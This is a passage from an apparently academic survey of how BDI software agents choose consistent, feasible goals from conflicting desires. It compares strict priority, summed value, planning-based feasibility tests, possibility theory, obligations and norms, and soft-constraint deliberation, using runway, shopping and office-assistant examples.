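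| Intention revision | Success in every foreseen environment, if any non-empty set of intentions allows it | Comparing sets of intentions across environments | Alternative plans, possible environments, a test for success |
| GROVE | The most preferred coherent future, given the agent's beliefs | Comparing a rapidly growing number of interleavings | Preconditions and effects of every action, preferences |
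| Tree search | No guarantee of the best order | As many simulations as time allows | A model of the actions and a way to score results |

CAN, GOAL and the Jadex life cycle require relatively little computation, but they cannot predict that one plan will undo the effects of another. Summaries, GROVE and tree search can, but they need the descriptions of actions that plan libraries were meant to make unnecessary.

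A system may not need a complete description, however, because two plans can interfere only through something they both depend on or affect, such as the robot's location, its battery or the runway. A designer could therefore start by declaring only how each plan uses these shared things. If different people write the plans, they have to agree on what is shared. The system will still miss any conflict over something that wasn't declared.

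## Choosing consistent and feasible goals from conflicting desires

An agent needs to revise conflicting intentions less often if it chooses its goals well in the first place. To choose well, it has to generate candidate goals, discard those it cannot achieve, and select a consistent set from the rest.

Suppose that it is 18:50 and the airport system has four candidate goals for its only runway:

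| Candidate goal | Value |
|---|---|
| Inspect the runway from 18:58 to 19:04 | 6 |
| Land QF001 at 19:00 | 4 |
| Land QF003 at 19:02 | 4 |
| Land QF005 at 18:55 | 5 |

QF005 is still half an hour away, so the system discards its landing. The inspection would close the runway and prevent QF001 and QF003 from landing on time. Those two landings are compatible because they are two minutes apart. The system can therefore choose either the inspection or both landings.

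Discarding infeasible candidate goals first saves work, because each removal halves the number of sets to consider. Removing five of twenty candidates, for example, reduces the number of sets from 1,048,576 to 32,768, counting the empty set. The system still has to test whole sets, since goals that are feasible separately may not be feasible together.

### Strict priority and summed value

Under *strict priority*, the system chooses the most important candidate first and rejects whatever conflicts with it, so it inspects the runway. Under *summed value*, it adds up the values in each consistent set and chooses the set with the highest total, so it lands both flights, for 8 points instead of 6.

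Dastani and van der Torre, in *Wat is a Joint Goal?*, make strict priority exact by extending a ranking of single desires to sets of desires. Set A ranks at least as high as set B if, for every desire that is only in B, some more important desire is only in A. They compare decisions by the desires each would leave unsatisfied. Landing the flights leaves the inspection unsatisfied, and inspecting the runway leaves the two landings unsatisfied. The inspection outranks each landing, so leaving it out is worse, and the system should inspect.

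The two rules agree whenever each desire is worth more than all the less important ones combined. They disagree in the example only because the inspection is worth 6, which is less than 4 + 4. If it were worth 9, both rules would choose it.

Under strict priority, the agent would choose the inspection even if forty flights were waiting. That is right if someone has reported debris on the runway, because no number of punctual landings makes up for a crash, but wrong if the inspection is routine and matters only slightly more than one landing.

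Summed value avoids this mistake but needs more accurate numbers. If each landing were worth 2.9 instead of 4, the total would be 5.8 and the system would inspect. Strict priority needs only the order of importance, which is easier for people to give.

Adding values also assumes that the value of one goal does not depend on the others. This assumption is false for the shopping agent that committed itself to three copies of one book. If one copy is worth $50 to the user, adding the values gives $150 for three copies, but the second and third are worth almost nothing to her. A designer would have to assign values to sets of purchases rather than to each purchase separately.

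Many theories cannot express either rule. Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, observe that most formal models of goals and goal change treat all goals as equally important. A system built on such a model could at most count goals, so it would land the two flights but have no reason to choose between the inspection and a single landing.

### Ranking whole sets

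Thangarajah and colleagues (2002) leave the choice of rule open. Their framework takes an explicit list of desires and a preference ordering over *sets* of goals. When desires conflict, it uses the ordering to choose one consistent set of goals. Strict priority and summed value are both orderings of this kind.

Different orderings correspond to different commitment strategies, so the designer can make the agent more or less persistent by changing the ordering. Suppose landing QF001 is already a goal when the request for an inspection arrives. The system rejects the inspection if the ordering ranks sets that keep the existing goals above those that don't, but drops the landing if the ordering is based only on importance.

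In the experiments mentioned earlier, they found that keeping a simple class of desires consistent adds no significant overhead. Specifying how to rank sets of desires is a separate difficulty. Ten desires have 1,024 subsets, so a designer can't realistically rank them one by one and needs a rule that generates the ranking.

Dastani and van der Torre do not give their agent goals. The agent has rules for what it believes and desires in given circumstances, and it picks the decision that leaves the least important desires unsatisfied. They prove that the agent behaves as if it were pursuing a set of goals, which can be inferred from its decision. A program could instead calculate the possible sets of goals first and then look for a decision that achieves one of them. They concede that calculating the goals is still hard, and suggest either using rules of thumb or restricting the logic.

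### Using a planner to test desires

All these rules presuppose that the system knows which candidates are feasible. Most BDI systems look for a stored plan, but X-BDI tries to construct one. Meneguzzi, Zorzo and colleagues, in *Incorporating Planning into BDI Systems*, describe a version that works as follows:

1. The programmer gives each desire a priority and, if necessary, a condition under which the agent has it.
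2. The system collects the *eligible* desires. These are the ones whose conditions hold, that the agent has not yet satisfied, and that it does not expect to come true without its help. They may conflict.
3. The system ranks the subsets of the eligible desires by preference.
4. It turns a subset into a planning problem, in which its beliefs describe the starting point and the desires describe the result.
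5. A planning program called Graphplan either finds a sequence of actions or establishes that none exists. If none exists, the system tries another subset.
6. The agent commits itself to the most preferred subset that has a plan, and the steps of the plan become further intentions.

X-BDI's use of Graphplan tests consistency and feasibility together. In the runway example, if the programmer had described how an inspection affects the runway, Graphplan would find no plan that both inspects the runway and lands the flights on time. X-BDI would then use its ranking of subsets of desires to choose between the inspection and the landings. It still needs a rule, such as strict priority or summed value, to derive that ranking from the priorities of single desires.

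Desires that the agent does not select remain among its desires. If a more important one becomes possible later, the system reconsiders its choice.

Meneguzzi and colleagues tested the system on a simulated factory cell with four processing units and two conveyor belts. One component had to pass through units 1, 2 and 3, and Graphplan found a six-step plan. When a second component arrived that needed units 3 and 4, the system made a new plan for both. The original X-BDI, which reasoned about plans in a slower general-purpose logic, could not solve this problem.

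The test shows that a faster planner helps, but it does not show how well X-BDI chooses between desires, because the system could satisfy all the eligible desires each time. A harder test would include conflicting desires. With ten eligible desires, the system would have to try up to 1,023 subsets, and planning can be slow even for a single subset.

### Degrees of possibility

Graphplan gives a yes-or-no answer, but an agent's beliefs are often uncertain. *Belief-goal relationships in possibilistic goal generation* (da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, 2010) bases its account on *possibility theory*, which represents uncertainty with degrees of possibility instead of probabilities.

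In possibility theory, every situation has a degree of possibility from 0 (impossible) to 1 (entirely possible), and at least one situation has degree 1. A statement is as possible as the most possible situation in which it is true. Its *necessity*, or how certain it is, equals 1 minus the possibility of its negation.

Suppose that the airport system assigns a possibility of 1 to calm air and 0.7 to a headwind, and that QF003 can land at 19:02 only in calm air. The landing is then entirely possible, with a possibility of 1, but far from certain, with a necessity of 0.3.

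da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi use degrees of this sort to extend Bratman's asymmetry thesis, discussed earlier, to the relation between goals and beliefs. They also show that their agents need not adopt the expected side effects of their goals, or adopt as goals the things they believe will happen anyway.

Degrees of possibility make it easy to select goals with a threshold. The system considers only the sets of desires whose possibility is high enough and chooses the most desirable set. It has to calculate the possibility of each set as a whole, because the inspection and QF001's landing may each have a possibility of 1 even though doing both has a possibility of 0.

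A threshold on possibility is weaker than a threshold on probability. If ten unrelated goals each have a possibility of 0.95, possibility theory normally gives the whole set 0.95, because it takes the lowest value. If the goals are independent and each has a probability of 0.95, the chance that all ten succeed is about 0.60. An agent that uses possibility may therefore take on too many goals, but it does not need the statistics that probabilities require.

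In a paper on algorithms for possibilistic agents, Tettamanzi argues that fixing an agent's goals in advance is acceptable only in the few domains where one can determine every possible goal beforehand. He presents procedures for choosing goals and reports that they lead to an efficient implementation.

### Obligations and norms

An agent that deals with others has obligations to consider as well as its own desires. BOID, named after beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, generates goals from all four. Thangarajah and colleagues describe it as selecting sets of goals using rules whose priorities depend on the agent's character.

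Suppose the system has an obligation to inspect the runway and a desire to land the two flights on time, but believes it cannot do both. A *social* agent ranks obligations above desires, so it inspects the runway, while a *selfish* agent ranks desires above obligations and lands the flights on time. A *realistic* agent ranks its beliefs above everything else, so it never concludes that it can do both just because it wants to.

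BOID ranks the sources of goals in a strict order, so it needs no values for individual goals. In a social agent, however, a trivial obligation outweighs an important desire unless the designer adds finer priorities. Thangarajah and colleagues report that a programming language for BOID agents records beliefs, goals, intentions and plans, but not desires.

Dignum and colleagues similarly derive goals from desires, obligations and *norms*, which are the standing rules of a group. Each of the three produces a ranking of the possible outcomes, and the agent must combine the rankings before it can choose.

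The shopping agent, which has to decide which seller to pay, illustrates the problem. Its obligations favour Amazon, which charges $10 for cancelling. The norms favour eBay, because breaking a public commitment does the most harm to the agent's reputation. The user's desire to save money favours the broker, El Cheapo.

The table gives the complete rankings. The prices include the cancellation fee where it applies, and the lower places under obligations and norms are assumed for illustration.

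| Place | Obligations | Norms | Desires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amazon | eBay | El Cheapo ($38) |
| 2 | eBay | El Cheapo | Amazon ($40) |
| 3 | El Cheapo | Amazon | eBay ($45) |

A majority vote does not determine which seller the agent should pay, because for each seller, two of the three rankings put another seller above it. Two put Amazon above eBay, two put eBay above El Cheapo, and two put El Cheapo above Amazon.

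This is an instance of a general difficulty. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings always has a handful of properties that each seem reasonable. One is that the result respects any unanimous preference, and another is that no single ranking always decides the outcome. Dignum and colleagues note that the theorem applies to one agent's competing motives as well as to voters. They discuss three ways around it:

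- **Let one source always win.** An agent that puts obligations first is *dutiful*, one that puts norms first is *social*, and one that puts desires first is *hedonistic*. This is simple but ignores how much is at stake.
- **Convert everything to one scale.** A strong desire can then outweigh a minor obligation. Dignum and colleagues object that the weights are fixed, although gaining $10 matters less to someone with a higher income.
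- **Follow any two sources that agree.** If obligations and norms agree, for example, the agent should follow them even against its desires, because sanctions from others could hamper its later goals.

They recommend the two-source rule mainly for choices between two alternatives. It gives no answer for the three sellers, because each source ranks a different seller first. They suggest that the agent could then reason about the consequences of each choice.

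In the story, the agent avoids the choice by changing the situation. It persuades Amazon to waive the fee. It offers to pay eBay, but then discovers that the eBay seller misdescribed the book, so it can cancel the bid. It then buys the book from El Cheapo and satisfies its desires, obligations and norms.

### Computing the attitudes from ranked outcomes

The methods so far select from desires the agent already has. In *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015) object to fixing the agent's attitudes in advance. They argue that in the BDI approach, the designer specifies desires and intentions independently and the system checks only afterwards whether they are consistent, so an agent may have intentions that contradict its beliefs. They propose computing desires, goals and intentions from a single ranked list of acceptable outcomes.

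In their example, Alice is deciding what to do on Saturday. She would most like to visit John, then to visit her parents, and then to watch a film at home. Her attitudes follow from this list:

- Every outcome on the list is a *desire*.
- The outcome she prefers most is her *goal*.
- The best outcome that does not conflict with her beliefs is her *intention*.
- The best outcome that conflicts with neither her beliefs nor any norm is her *social intention*.

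| Situation | Goal | Intention | Social intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| John is at home | Visit John | Visit John | Visit John |
| John is away | Visit John | Visit her parents | Visit her parents |
| John is confined to his home and may not have visitors | Visit John | Visit John | Visit her parents |

The list gives the agent a fallback. When Alice learns that John is away, she does not have to deliberate again, because her next choice is already on the list. An airport system could store "land at 19:01, otherwise 19:03, otherwise 19:20" in the same way.

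Alice keeps the goal of visiting John even when she knows he is away, so goals in this theory need not be feasible. They are closer to what earlier sections call desires, and only intentions meet the usual requirements for goals. Intentions need to be feasible only in the weak sense that Alice does not believe the outcome is impossible.

Desires may conflict if they come from different lists. If John is ill, Alice may also have a list that begins with not visiting him, so she desires both to visit him and not to. But if she prefers one list to the other, the weaker of the conflicting desires no longer counts as a desire. On this account, the researcher who would rather finish her paper than play basketball would stop wanting to play if the two desires conflicted directly. This rules out the kind of conflict that Bernard Williams thought could remain after a decision.

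Governatori and colleagues prove that the time needed to compute an agent's attitudes grows only in proportion to the size of its set of rules, which is far faster than searching through every set of goals. This is partly because the theory settles conflicts by ranking one rule above another, without comparing totals. An agent using it could choose the inspection over either landing, but could not take into account that the two landings are worth more together.

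Their objection applies better to BDI logics than to BDI systems. The logics specify which combinations of attitudes are acceptable but not where the attitudes come from, whereas Rao and Georgeff's interpreter generates options and forms intentions as it runs. The alternative also needs input in advance, typically ranked lists from the agent's designer. It is an improvement because the designer has to specify only the preferences, and the intentions then change automatically when the agent's beliefs do.

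### Requests from a user

Karen Myers and Neil Yorke-Smith developed their framework, mentioned earlier, for an office assistant whose user may make conflicting requests.

Thangarajah and colleagues adopt this framework, and they trace an important part of the gap between BDI theories and working systems to the difference between candidate goals and goals. The assistant keeps the two apart. Its desires lead to candidate goals, such as interviewing two applicants at the same hour. It may adopt a set of candidates as goals only if the set meets four conditions:

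- **Self-consistency.** The goals are consistent with one another.
- **Coherence.** They are consistent with one another given the agent's current beliefs.
- **Feasibility.** The agent can achieve them together, given its intentions and available plans.
- **Reasonableness.** They make sense together, given its beliefs and intentions. A second laptop in two days fails this test for most office workers.

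The user can also give the assistant *advice* about which goals to adopt, such as "Attend only one conference this summer", or about how to carry them out, such as "Fly on a US carrier". Advice lets the user influence how the assistant settles conflicts without foreseeing each one. But advice can conflict with requests or with other advice, so the assistant needs a way to weigh it.

### Conflicts as soft constraints

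In *A Soft COP Model for Goal Deliberation in a BDI Agent*, Thangarajah and colleagues propose a way to choose consistent and feasible goals from conflicting desires. They argue that filtering the candidate goals for the largest acceptable subset puts too much weight on the current goals. In their view, an agent should also consider changing its existing goals and intentions, or changing the world, to make room for a new goal.

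In the runway example, the system could check whether the inspection can wait until 19:05. If it can, the system achieves all three goals, for a total of 14. Thangarajah and colleagues expect most conflicts in practice to concern resources, and note that rescheduling can often resolve these.

Their agent therefore chooses between possible *next states of mind*. A state of mind consists of beliefs, desires, candidate goals, adopted goals and intentions. The agent can move to a new state by adopting or rejecting a candidate goal, or by modifying, revoking or suspending an adopted goal. A suspended goal becomes a candidate again, so the agent keeps a record of a request that it cannot pursue for now.

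The agent chooses between these states by solving a *constraint optimisation problem*, which means finding values for variables that satisfy a set of constraints and score as high as possible on some measure. Here the variables are the parts of the next state of mind. Some constraints are *hard*, such as the rules for moving from one state to another. Others are *soft*, such as the user's advice, and the agent may violate them but incurs a penalty.

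Each soft constraint gives every option a score between 0 and 1, and the option's overall score is the *lowest* of these. The agent prefers the option with the highest overall score. Suppose a user asks her assistant to arrange a trip to AAMAS, a conference on software agents, but lacks the money. The assistant is already buying her a laptop and booking another conference, CP. The scores below are invented for illustration.

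| Option | Keep existing intentions | Attend AAMAS | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline AAMAS | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cancel the laptop | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Shorten the CP trip and apply for a travel grant | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

This rule favours compromises, because a very low score on one constraint is enough to rank an option low. But it ignores every score except the lowest. An option with scores of 1.0 and 0.6 would tie with the compromise, although it is better on one constraint and no worse on the other.

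The agent therefore also uses a measure of value, such as the total weight of the goals it adopts. As before, it can either sum the two scores or give the constraint score strict priority and use value only to break ties.

Thangarajah and colleagues consider the conference case when the account holds $850, the laptop purchase is 90% complete and the CP trip is 25% complete. The user has told the assistant not to drop any intention and given AAMAS a high priority. The assistant decides to attend only the main part of CP and to apply for a grant. If it gets the grant, it can adopt the AAMAS trip as a goal.

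The result is sensible, but it does not follow from the stated measure alone. The measure adds up the weights of the goals the agent adopts, and Thangarajah and colleagues do not give the weights. The grant application matters only because it might pay for AAMAS later, but in the model the agent chooses goals for one cycle at a time, without considering later cycles. The application would therefore need its own weight to reflect this later benefit.

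They also list things an agent might consider when deciding how committed it is to a goal, including deadlines, penalties for withdrawing, the chance of success and the effort already spent. The last of these is questionable. If a goal is worth 10 units of effort and finishing it takes 1 more, the agent should finish, whatever it has spent so far. If finishing would take 12 more, it should stop, even if it has already spent 9. Past effort is useful only as a sign of how much work is left, or of what the agent would lose by withdrawing.

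Thangarajah and colleagues leave open how to solve the optimisation problem, and say that experiments are needed to find out whether it takes too much computation for a reactive agent. When no option is clearly best, their assistant can ask the user, for example, whether to give up the laptop so that she can attend both conferences. For an office assistant, asking may be better than any automatic rule, because the user often has priorities she has never stated.

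### From decision trees to yes-or-no desires

Decision theory instead ranks actions by expected value and trades conflicting desires off against each other. Rao and Georgeff showed in a 1995 paper how to get from decision theory to a BDI model, which also makes clear what the model leaves out.

They start with a decision tree, which contains the agent's choices, chance events with probabilities, and a payoff at the end of each path. They transform it as follows:

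1. For each outcome of a chance event, make a copy of the tree in which that outcome is certain. Repeat this until no chance events remain. Each copy is a possible world that contains only choices.
2. Use the probabilities of the copies to represent the agent's beliefs.
3. Use the payoffs on the paths to represent its desires.
4. Apply a decision rule, such as maximising expected value, and keep only the best paths. The resulting trees represent its intentions.

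Suppose that the system must choose between inspecting the runway and landing the two flights, and that a headwind would make QF003 late. The chance of a headwind is *h*. The transformation produces two worlds:

| World | Probability | Payoff for inspecting | Payoff for landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 − *h* | 6 | 8 |
| Headwind | *h* | 6 | 4 |

The expected value of landing is 8(1 − *h*) + 4*h*, or 8 − 4*h*, which is greater than 6 when *h* is below one half. With a 10% chance of a headwind, landing is worth 7.6 and the system should land the flights. With a 90% chance, landing is worth 4.4 and the system should inspect. The system has to make the same choice in both worlds because it does not yet know which one it is in.

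An agent using *maximin*, a more cautious rule, picks the option whose worst result is best. The agent chooses the inspection whenever a headwind is possible, since the worst result with the inspection is 6 instead of 4.

Rao and Georgeff then replace probabilities and payoffs with yes-or-no values to obtain their logic, which is the first step that loses information. The system now believes only that a headwind is possible and that calm air is possible, and each path is either desirable or not. If both inspecting and landing count as desirable, the model is the same for a 10% chance of a headwind as for a 90% chance, although the right decisions differ. The intentions can still record which path the system chose, but nothing else in the model explains the choice.

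Rao and Georgeff had good reasons for this step. Designers often lack reliable probabilities and payoffs, and decision theory does not specify when an agent should stick to an earlier decision. A logic without numerical probabilities and payoffs can describe commitment even when nobody can estimate the value of landing on time.

The methods in this section restore some of the information that the step removed. A strict ranking restores the order of the payoffs, and possibility theory restores degrees of belief. Neither is enough to find how likely a headwind must be to change the decision, because that requires both probabilities and values.

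Even a system that has all the numbers it needs to choose between goals should not always do the calculation. The decision cycle that Thangarajah and colleagues propose includes a step in which the agent checks whether deliberating is worthwhile. In calm air, choosing the landings over the inspection gains 2 points, but the system loses 4 if the calculation takes so long that QF003 misses its slot.
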